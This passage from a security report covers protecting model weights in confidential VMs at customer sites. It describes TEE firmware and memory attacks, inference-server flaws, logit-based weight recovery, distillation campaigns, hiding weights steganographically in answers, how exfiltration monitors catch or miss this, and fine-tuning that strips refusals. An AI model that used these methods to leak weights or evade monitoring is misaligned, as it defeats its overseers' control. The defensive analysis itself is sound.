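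Seals and inspections are cheaper. Inspectors should focus more on broken seals than on finding an interposer, because an attacker can remove the interposer after extracting a key. A BadRAM module may show no sign of tampering, since the attack changes only the data in one of its chips. Yearly inspections would leave an attacker plenty of time, so the vendor of a valuable model should also use sensors that immediately report an opened case.

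Cameras can show who opened the server, but the customer controls the room and the cameras' power and network connection. The vendor would have to refuse the next lease whenever the camera feed was lost, so the customer would have one more way to lose access to the model by accident. Many customers would also object to another company filming their server room.

De Meulemeester and Wilke name two fundamental remedies for the weakness that these attacks exploit: stronger memory encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned, and memory built closer to the processor. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the slot where an interposer fits, though a skilled attacker could still reach the connections. Putting memory inside the processor's package hides most of the wiring. GPUs already do this with high-bandwidth memory, which makes probing difficult whether or not the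 GPU encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and Jain and colleagues disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs do. The drawback of building memory closer to the processor is that the customer can't add more or replace a faulty module.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes authenticating the traffic between the processor and its memory modules. The memory manufacturer would build a secret key into each module. The processor would check the module's identity at start-up, and the two would attach encrypted authentication codes to the data they exchange. This avoids a large tree of counters, but it needs new memory modules, and the vendor would have to trust the memory manufacturer too. The scheme wouldn't stop a listening attack unless the encryption changed with every write.

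Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode for encrypted memory. Intel says this mode can help against attacks such as Battering RAM, which make two addresses refer to the same memory location. It doesn't claim that the mode stops devices that only read memory traffic, such as the one used in TEE.fail, so a vendor should require the mode but not expect it to prevent that attack.

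| Countermeasure | Where it exists | Status for an eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| List of registered processors | Sakurai's tool; several blockchain projects are adopting lists | Usable now for the CPU; Sakurai's tests didn't include GPUs |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | HSMs | Established for small devices; the design with an HSM inside the server is a proposal |
| Seals, inspections and cameras | Ordinary security practice | Usable now, but none of these studies tested them against a dishonest customer |
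| Memory inside the package | High-bandwidth memory on data-centre GPUs | Standard for the GPUs, but not for the CPU's main memory |
| Integrity mode for CPU memory | Recent Intel Xeon processors | Available, against some attacks |
| Authenticated memory modules | *SecDDR*'s research design | Proposal |

As a last resort, Intel can revoke the stolen key's certificate, and the vendor can remove the processor from its own approved list without waiting for Intel. But someone has to notice the theft first, and a forged request looks like an ordinary restart. The vendor is most likely to notice a request that doesn't fit the server's history, such as one for a second key release while the server is still renewing its lease. The vendor could look for such requests and ask the customer to explain them, but by then the customer may already have the weights.

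## Software flaws, side channels and administrative mistakes

A customer can attack most of an on-site deployment without opening the server. Its administrators control the host's software and firmware, and its staff can send the model any prompt. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account gets the same access. With that access, a single flaw in the vendor's software, a chip maker's firmware or the vendor's own procedures may expose the weights.

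### Flaws in the inference server

The inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers prompts, has to process whatever users send it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in the code that reads this input could let an attacker run programs inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) or extract its memory. Attestation can't detect such a mistake in an approved program.

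Two widely used servers had flaws of this kind in 2025. One flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-62164, affected the open-source server vLLM from version 0.10.2 until version 0.11.1 fixed it. vLLM could accept prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a client sends in place of text. It unpacked them without enough checking, so a malformed request could make it write outside the memory meant for the data. This could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it.

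NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server had a chain of three flaws, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334, in releases before 25.07. An oversized request produced an error message that contained the name of a private memory region. Without logging in, an attacker could then use an ordinary Triton feature to read and write that region and take over the server.

If an attacker takes over the server in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), their code runs inside the hardware-protected environment. That code could read the weights from the GPUs through the driver the server uses. It could also look for the data key, which programs in NVIDIA's Kubernetes design can fetch from a local address. Restricting the CVM's outgoing connections would make it harder to send out a terabyte of weights, but the attacker could still send out a 32-byte key in a single answer to a prompt.

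The vendor can limit the damage by leaving out features it doesn't need, such as prompt embeddings, and by closing the local key address once the weights have loaded. It can also have one program read requests and another control the GPUs, so that a mistake in the first doesn't immediately expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only the necessary libraries, because a flaw in any library endangers the whole TEE.

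A malicious host could attack the CVM through network replies as well as prompts. The CVM contains small programs that look up network addresses and contact the key broker, and the customer's host carries their traffic. The host could pose as the server at the other end and send these programs malformed replies.

An attacker can still exploit a flaw the vendor has fixed if the old image stays on its approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

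### Flaws in processors and their firmware

AMD's SEV-SNP uses the reverse map table, which records the owner of each page of memory, to keep the host out of a CVM. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) attacks this table while the processor is creating it. The table sits in ordinary memory and, once finished, blocks unauthorised changes to itself. While a security processor inside the chip is filling it in, a temporary barrier keeps other components out of that memory.

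The barrier doesn't cover the CPU's caches, small stores of recently used data. A malicious hypervisor can make a change in a cache and write it to memory once the barrier is gone. A single 8-byte change disables the table's protection. The researchers then forged attestation values, turned on debugging, and read and wrote CVM memory, succeeding every time. The attack works on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

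Two attacks published in 2026 reach similar results through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. In *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), altered start-up firmware misdirects memory writes and corrupts a critical SEV-SNP data structure. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor makes the security processor write to what looks like ordinary memory but is a control component that the hypervisor has no permission to change. This write switches off the checks that keep other devices out of CVM memory. The attack takes 1 to 25 milliseconds.

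According to Tom's Hardware, Fabricked can turn on debugging after attestation, without the CVM detecting the change. The key broker would therefore receive evidence that debugging is off and release the data key, which the customer could then read from the CVM's memory.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to continue after finishing a task. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), this lets a malicious host run code and gain higher privileges inside the CVM. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 4.6 out of 10. Such ratings are lower when the attacker needs administrator rights, but an on-site customer has those rights from the first day.

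Intel's TDX had a comparable flaw. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes five vulnerabilities that Google found in a review carried out with Intel's help. The worst was in the feature that moves a running CVM from one machine to another. To exploit it, the host interrupts the transfer and calls a different set-up function with the debug setting and a deliberately invalid value. The function fails because of the invalid value but leaves debugging on. When the transfer resumes, the host can read everything in the CVM.

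The customer wouldn't need a second server, because the same machine can be both sender and receiver. The attack works only if the CVM's settings allow migration. A vendor can refuse to release keys to a CVM with migration enabled, which Swidowski and colleagues recommended doing until the fix was fully deployed. Migration and another new feature helped add 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module, so even a vendor that uses neither feature depends on much more code than before.

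| Flaw | Processors | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (CVE-2025-0033) | AMD Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Control of the hypervisor when SEV-SNP starts | Forged attestation, debugging, access to CVM memory | Firmware (BIOS) update |
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Confirmed on AMD Zen 5; updates also cover Zen 3 and 4 | Control of the start-up firmware | Forged attestation, debugging, access to CVM memory | Firmware updates from November and December 2025 |
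| BREAKFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | Control of the hypervisor | Forged attestation, debugging | Giersfeld and colleagues propose stop-gap and longer-term fixes |
| StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Administrator rights on the host | Code execution inside the CVM | Updates to microcode, the processor's internal instructions, from July 2025 |
| Microcode signature flaw (CVE-2024-56161) | Several AMD EPYC generations | Administrator rights on the host | Malicious microcode that can read or alter a CVM | Firmware update |
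| TDX migration flaw (CVE-2025-30513) | Intel processors with migration support | Control of the host, and a CVM that allows migration | Access to everything in the CVM | TDX module 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor |

The flaws in the table are all in CPUs, but this is weak evidence that GPUs are safer, because outsiders have had less chance to examine NVIDIA's confidential mode.

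### How firmware versions enter attestation

A machine with old firmware must not be able to pass as an updated one. If the firmware merely wrote its version number into the evidence, an attacker who controlled old firmware could write a newer number. AMD therefore makes the signing key depend on the version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains the calculation. Each firmware component has a security version between 0 and 255, and the processor starts from a secret value, s(255). It calculates the values for lower versions by applying a digest function, H, repeatedly:

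s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

Firmware version v receives a key derived from s(v). According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, fixing Fabricked on EPYC 7003 processors requires SEV-SNP firmware version 29 and a separate flag. Computing s(29) takes 255 − 29 = 226 applications of H, and computing s(28) takes one more. An attacker who controls version 28 would have to reverse H to get the key for version 29, which nobody can do in practice. The broker can tell the versions apart because AMD certifies a different public key for each.

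This protection fails if someone obtains s(255), the seed that *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracted from EPYC Milan. The researchers couldn't read the fuses that store the seed, but they could burn them. Burning a fuse that holds a 0 changes it to a 1, which changes the processor's signing key, while burning one that already holds a 1 has no effect. By burning each of the 256 fuses in turn and restarting each time to see whether the signing key has changed, an attacker can work out the whole seed.

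AMD replied that it didn't think any action was necessary, because the attack first requires an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This requirement does little to protect a vendor, because the older flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and a customer can reinstall the old firmware that the attack needs.

Each component also needs its own minimum version. On EPYC 9005 processors, the fix for Fabricked raises the SEV-SNP firmware version to 5. The fix for StackWarp changes the microcode version instead, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives different minimum microcode versions for two designs within that series. A broker that checked only the SEV-SNP firmware version would accept a server still vulnerable to StackWarp.

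Intel's evidence also contains version numbers. After a serious flaw, Intel can carry out what it calls TCB recovery, which makes machines with outdated components show a reduced security status. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a test of TDX with an NVIDIA H100 on Google Cloud. In that set-up, Intel's verification service returned the status as one field among many and left the recipient to decide what to do about it, so a vendor that ignores this field in its policy gets no benefit from the recovery.

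### When a customer is slow to patch

AMD's fixes reach customers through server and motherboard makers, which build them into their own firmware updates. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server company Thomas-Krenn, lists the firmware versions that fix RMPocalypse on the motherboards the company sells. Thomas-Krenn tests updates before offering them, and refers customers to the motherboard makers if they can't wait. The customer then has to run its own tests and usually restart the server. AMD processors can load some fixes while running, but the fix for Fabricked is part of the start-up firmware, so it requires a restart.

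A flaw may become public before the customer has installed the update, perhaps because of a delay at the board maker that the customer can't control. If the vendor raises the minimum version, the broker refuses the key and the model stops at the next restart or lease renewal. If the vendor leaves the minimum unchanged, it keeps sending keys to a machine with a known flaw. The code for RMPocalypse and Fabricked is public, so an attacker doesn't have to work out the method alone.

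A grace period for installing updates does little against a dishonest customer, who has a reason to delay the update. BREAKFAST takes at most 25 milliseconds, so any period long enough to install an update is also long enough to steal a key. Grace periods make more sense when the vendor trusts the customer and mainly fears outside intruders, who need time to get into the host.

The lease adds to the delay. If the vendor allows 14 days to patch and the customer holds a 30-day lease renewed daily, a customer that blocks the vendor's refusal to renew it could run the unpatched server for about 44 days.

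The vendor can avoid some of these disputes by always requiring recent firmware. AMD released a microcode patch for StackWarp in July 2025, and the attack became public in January 2026. A contract that gave customers 90 days to install every security update would have required them to install the patch months before the attack became public. Customers with two servers can update one while the other keeps running.

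If the customer still misses the deadline, the vendor can withhold new model versions while the old one keeps running. This risks only the weights already on the site. For a very valuable model, refusing the key is probably the better choice once working attack code is public, because the customer can end the outage by updating, but the vendor can't recover leaked weights.

### What side channels reveal

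Software on the host can exploit some side channels by observing a computation's timing and memory use, and sometimes its power consumption. Measuring electromagnetic emissions takes an antenna close to the chip.

An attacker can infer a model's structure from the pattern of its matrix multiplications. Software multiplies large matrices in blocks, so the number of times it repeats the same instructions reveals the size of the matrices. A series of these counts reveals the number and size of the layers. Cache Telepathy, a 2020 attack, monitored the caches of an ordinary CPU running two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which have about 138 million and 26 million weights. It narrowed their possible structures to a small number but recovered no weights. This would be a minor loss for many vendors, because a readable header on an encrypted model file reveals much of the same information.

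Recovering the weights takes much finer measurements. A chip's power use and emissions depend slightly on the numbers it multiplies. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict the emissions for many inputs and compare the predictions with measurements. A one-byte weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all and choose the one whose predictions fit best.

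CSI NN, published in 2019, used this method to recover weights from small networks on microcontrollers, simple chips with less than a megabyte of storage. BarraCUDA later recovered weights from the GPU of NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a board for small devices. The 1 TB example model is far larger than any of these networks, and its eight GPUs do thousands of multiplications at once, so the signals from those multiplications overlap.

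The CPU's deterministic memory encryption also leaks information. According to Unmitigated Risk, HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights this way. Zhang and colleagues note that AMD hasn't eliminated such attacks, but that software inside the CVM can defend against them. The example model's weights stay in GPU memory while it runs, so an observer of the CPU's memory sees them only during loading.

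The size of the model is a strong defence against slow leaks. Suppose a side channel reveals 1,000 bits a second:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits of weights ÷ 1,000 ≈ 254 years

256 bits of data key ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.26 seconds

A vendor should therefore worry more about the decryption key than about the weights. The loading program should use the processor's built-in AES instructions, which avoid the memory look-ups through which older encryption software leaked keys. It should also delete the key as soon as loading finishes, so that a customer that wants more side-channel measurements has to restart the model. Each restart adds another request for the key to the broker's log.

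Side channels can also expose the customer's prompts. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay (2026), which reconstructed prompts word for word by watching how a program inside a TDX machine used the cache while splitting text into tokens. A customer that runs its own host already knows its prompts, so the risk is that an intruder or outside contractor controls the host. Swidowski and colleagues' review of TDX excluded attacks based on memory-access patterns, so the fixes from that review don't show that TDX now resists TDXRay.

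### Mistakes in running the system

Engineers need debugging while they build a system, and they can forget to forbid it later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. The attestation evidence shows whether debugging was on when the CVM started, and CENSUS found this in a separate field in Intel's results. The vendor's policy has to require that debugging was off.

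Permission to edit an access policy can be as dangerous as a bad rule in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at the vendor's cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and their key in the same account, adds a rule that grants access, and decrypts the weights. This can work even if the original policy had no flaws. The vendor can require two people to approve policy changes and can keep the weights and keys in separate accounts.

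Attestation measurements leave out some settings. The host gives a virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites a 2025 attack, BadAML, in which a malicious host used these tables to put its own code into the core of a CVM's operating system. Attestation of the start-up software didn't cover the tables.

When CENSUS started a CVM from a single bundled image, the register RTMR[2] stayed at zero. This is normal for such an image, but a vendor that relies on RTMR[2] to verify its inference server would not detect a changed server, because the register would still be zero. To find such gaps, the vendor should change each important file and setting in a test and confirm that the broker then refuses the key.

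An intruder could get malicious code into the vendor's image without breaking into the build system, by compromising a programmer's computer or the tools that build the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that the set-up for one TEE's build tools downloaded them over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them. Rebuilding the image on a second machine and comparing digests helps only if that machine is independent. Two machines copied from the same infected template would produce the same malicious image.

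The vendor's own key administrators are harder to guard against, because their job gives them access. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key service only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This can work alongside leases if a separate service signs the renewals. However, a customer whose server restarts at night may have to wait for the vendor's staff to connect the key service.

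A dishonest employee may not need the key service to steal the weights, because training usually leaves the vendor with an unencrypted copy. A badly protected backup of that copy would defeat all the precautions at the customer's site. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe destroying the unencrypted copy after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE so that no employee ever has an unencrypted copy.

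| Failure | Who can exploit it | What it yields | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the inference server | Anyone who can send it a request | Code execution in the CVM, and possibly the weights or data key | Code review and hostile testing before approval; attestation catches only versions the vendor has withdrawn |
| Flaw in the processor or its firmware | Whoever controls the host | CVM memory or forged evidence | A minimum version for each component, once a fix exists |
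| Side channel | The host's administrator, or someone with instruments near the chip | A model's structure, prompts, keys, or the weights of small networks | Leakage tests before approval; attestation doesn't detect it |
| Debugging on at start-up | The host's administrator | CVM memory | The debug field in the evidence |
| Migration allowed on unpatched TDX | The host's administrator | CVM memory | The migration field and TDX module version in the evidence |
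| Over-broad policy | Anyone whom the extra rule admits | The data key | A second person's review of each policy change |
| Unmeasured setting | The host's administrator | Possible code execution in the CVM | Tests that change each setting and expect a refusal |
| Compromised build system | An intruder or employee at the vendor | Malicious code in an approved image | A rebuild on an independent machine |
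| Dishonest key administrator | That administrator | Data keys for any customer | Dual approval, and logs that the administrator can't edit |

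## Copying or misusing the model through its own answers

Even if the hardware is secure, the firmware is current, and neither side makes a mistake, the customer can still send the example model any prompt and keep every answer. Designs that protect weights often don't address this problem. The threat model in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, for example, excludes model extraction through legitimate outputs.

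Someone can use a model's answers to copy all or part of it in several ways. In distillation, they train another model on the answers, which produces different weights that behave similarly. In parameter recovery, they calculate some of the original weights from detailed numerical outputs. In leakage through the output channel, an attacker who has already broken in makes the server send out pieces of the weight file disguised as answers. A vendor can block the known form of parameter recovery with a few settings and can slow leakage. Distillation is much harder to prevent because it uses the ordinary answers that the customer is paying for.

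### Calculating weights from detailed outputs

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If v is the list of h numbers that the model has calculated from the text so far, and W is its last layer of weights, the scores are:

s = W·v

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. Once an attacker has collected more than h lists of scores, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by seeing when this starts. A standard matrix calculation then gives W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

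In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method against commercial APIs. These APIs showed only the highest few scores but let users add a bias to any token's score. By varying the biases, the researchers could work out the full list of scores. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the unknown G. They also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

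The last layer is a small part of a large model. If the example model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension h of 16,384, its last layer would contain 1.6 billion of its trillion weights, or 0.16%. A vendor can avoid this loss by leaving support for scores and biases out of the approved software image, since the customer can't put it back without changing the measurement. The vendor should leave out both, because Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack that uses biases without seeing any scores.

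### Training a rival model on the answers

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can distil another company's model without permission, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

Most of the public figures for 2026 come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gave the figures for each laboratory. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger campaigns.

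| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

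These numbers are Anthropic's account of its competitors, which it identified from network addresses and other records that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic says that not all the traffic was purely for training, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from their own models.

An on-site customer wouldn't need fraudulent accounts. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens and the server generates 10,000 tokens a second, the customer could match Alibaba's total in under six months:

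151 million × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 15.1 million seconds ≈ 175 days

It might need far less time. Anthropic says its research found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. Claude shows users a summary of this reasoning to make the transcripts less useful for training. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that worked.

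In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that the claim concerns reasoning, so it doesn't show that distillers collected fewer ordinary answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the results are based on internal evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work.

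An on-site vendor can use part of this defence by keeping the full reasoning inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and returning only a summary. But a customer on a disconnected site could try 12,000 techniques, or far more, without the vendor knowing.

### Sending out the weights as answers

If an attacker takes over the inference server through a software flaw, the server's answers become a way to carry out the weights. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens lets each token represent 16 bits, or two bytes, if the attacker doesn't mind producing gibberish. The time needed is then:

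time = size of the weights ÷ (bytes per token × tokens per second)

For the example model:

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 500 million seconds ≈ 16 years

10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

A limit on output therefore gives the vendor time to notice a leak. If the server can send 100,000 tokens a second and somebody inspects it every 30 days, an attacker could have about half the weights by the first inspection. At 10,000 tokens a second, copying all the weights would take 579 days, and the server would be inspected 19 times in that period. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse copy can halve these times by rounding each weight from eight bits to four. An attacker with ten compromised servers can have each send a tenth of the file, which cuts the copying time to a tenth.

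The calculation also assumes that something outside the attacker's control enforces the limit. A compromised server can send data without running the model, as fast as its network connection allows, and a fast connection would carry the whole file within minutes. The vendor can enforce the limit with a separate network device in its own data centre, but on the customer's premises the customer owns the network. There, the vendor can have the CVM's operating system limit how fast the inference program sends data, which works until the attacker takes over the operating system too.

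### Checking answers by generating them again

Gibberish is easy to spot if anyone checks the model's answers, so a careful attacker would hide the data in normal text. Where a model could reasonably write either "big" or "large", the choice can encode one bit.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's token choices on a second, trusted server. Models normally pick tokens with some randomness, but a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. It can check a finished answer much faster than the first server wrote it, because it processes the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

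Honest servers running the same computation sometimes produce different tokens. GPUs round slightly differently from run to run, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that on one model with 30 billion parameters, their method leaves an attacker less than 0.5% of the output's capacity to carry data. At that rate, stealing the weights of a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

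A patient attacker may leave too little evidence in any single answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how much the answer counts. Honest traffic doesn't tend to push the score up. The alarm sounds at 200, and the chance that an honest server ever triggers it is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. (The full method averages seven such scores, which differ in how large a mismatch has to be to count.)

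The researchers tested the monitor on four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data in the right near-ties. The monitor still caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but it caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because that model's honest answers contain more mismatches to hide among.

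At these rates the weights are fairly safe, but the data key isn't:

| Hidden data per token | Time for 1 TB at 100,000 tokens a second | Tokens needed for the 32-byte data key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (gibberish) | 58 days | 16 |
| 0.18 bits (the highest rate tested without the seed) | 14 years | About 1,400 |
| 0.030 bits (undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 83 years | About 8,400 |

A few long answers could carry the key, which is another reason to delete it as soon as the weights have loaded.

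This method would be awkward to use at a customer's site. The vendor would need the customer's prompts to repeat the answers in its own data centre, but a customer willing to share its prompts could have used an API. A second protected server on the site could do the checking, but this would require more hardware and another copy of the weights to guard. The 1% guarantee also holds only if the prompts resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, and on site the customer chooses the prompts. The method also can't detect distillation, because a distiller collects genuine answers.

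### What the vendor no longer sees

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects suspected misuse of its hosted models, investigates it, tries to identify who is responsible, and bans the accounts. The company can also compare accounts, which matters because attackers spread their work across many of them. The Hacker News reported that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

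A vendor whose model runs on-site loses the traffic logs that all this depends on. If the same odd prompts appear at five customers' sites, each customer sees only its own share. The vendor doesn't know who the users are, so it can't ban one of them. It can only cut off the whole customer by refusing a lease. The vendor also reacts more slowly. Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, while a new filter for an on-site server needs a new software image, approved measurements and usually the customer's own tests.

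The loss is smaller in one respect because the vendor knows its on-site customers, so nobody can sign up under 5,000 false names. A customer could still distil the model itself, employees could misuse it, and intruders could get in with stolen logins.

Several substitutes can run on the customer's site:

| Substitute | What it handles best | How a dishonest customer can get around it | What the vendor learns |
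|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filters inside the attested image | Single requests that are plainly harmful | Splits a task into harmless-looking parts, or rewords it until it passes | Nothing |
| Limits enforced by the software in the CVM | Bulk copying | Copies slowly, with well-chosen prompts | Total use, at each renewal |
| Alerts without content | Patterns across many requests | Blocks the alerts | The type and time of an incident |
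| Logs held by the customer | Later investigation | Deletes the logs or refuses to show them | Whatever the customer shares |

Filters inside the image work without a network, and the customer can't remove them without failing attestation. But they can miss misuse that no single request reveals. For example, Anthropic found a company using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no individual conversation showed that users had been told they were talking to humans.

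The vendor can set limits through the token lease described earlier. If each 30-day lease allowed five billion tokens, an average of about 1,900 a second, the customer would need about 30 leases to match Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at 1,000 tokens each. But a busy customer will want a higher limit, and a distiller may need far fewer exchanges.

The vendor can include alerts in the lease renewal request, so that a customer that blocks the alerts also blocks the renewal. The CVM should sign the request but leave it readable, so the customer can check that it contains no prompts. False alarms are a serious drawback when the vendor can't look at the evidence. The Straits Times reports a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation safeguards. If an on-site filter achieved 0.1% per request, a customer sending a million honest requests a day would still trigger 1,000 false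 alarms a day.

To stop the customer from secretly editing the logs, the CVM can sign each entry and include in it a digest of the previous one, so that a missing entry breaks the chain. The customer can still withhold the logs, but it can't present a shortened version as complete.

### Who gets to read the logs

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Many regulated companies objected. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, these companies have rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. Letting Anthropic store such data would have meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. They objected only to Anthropic's staff reviewing the data, not to the review itself.

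Anthropic replied that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. For example, a stolen login produces requests that look normal one at a time. Anthropic says it deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI's head of product policy made a similar argument in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), describing somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

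This is a good argument for keeping a history, but it doesn't show that the vendor has to hold it. OpenAI says its system can follow risks over time without access to sensitive customer data. Anthropic later moved in the same direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day history in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reported the release of an early version in November. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the data behind it. The customer has to provide the staff to investigate.

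The arrangement works well when a thief is using a bank's login, since the bank and Anthropic both want to catch them. It would be much less effective against a customer that was itself distilling the model, because that customer would be investigating itself.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also says little about disconnected sites. The model still runs in a cloud, so the customer can't decide which exchanges enter the log. The cloud company, a third party, runs the scans, and Anthropic can close the account if it doesn't like the customer's response. At an air-gapped site, the customer would run the machine that produces the logs, the storage that holds them and the computer that scans them, and no alert would leave the building until a courier carried it out. (AWS AI Factories, covered in a later section, have safety checks of their own.)

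### When the customer trains the model further

Many customers want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)·B·A

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width, and α sets the strength of the correction. A square matrix W with 16,384 rows contains 268 million weights, while an adapter with r = 16 contains about 524,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many.

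The adapter is a separate file, so it can have a different owner from the base model. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* uses this separation to run a private adapter on top of a public base model. On a customer's site, the vendor would hold the key to the base model and the customer would hold the key to its adapter. The customer has good reason to insist on holding that key, since an adapter can reflect confidential training data. The adapter has to be trained inside the CVM because training uses the vendor's weights in readable form.

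The contract determines who owns an adapter, but ownership is of limited use to the customer. When its lease ends, the customer can keep the file but can't use it without the base model. It will also probably have to train a new adapter for each new version of that model. The customer should therefore make sure it can keep the training examples, which it could use with another vendor's model.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, even when the customer never sees the weights. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. Gomes adds that such changes are too small to make the person who modifies a model responsible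 as its provider under European guidelines.

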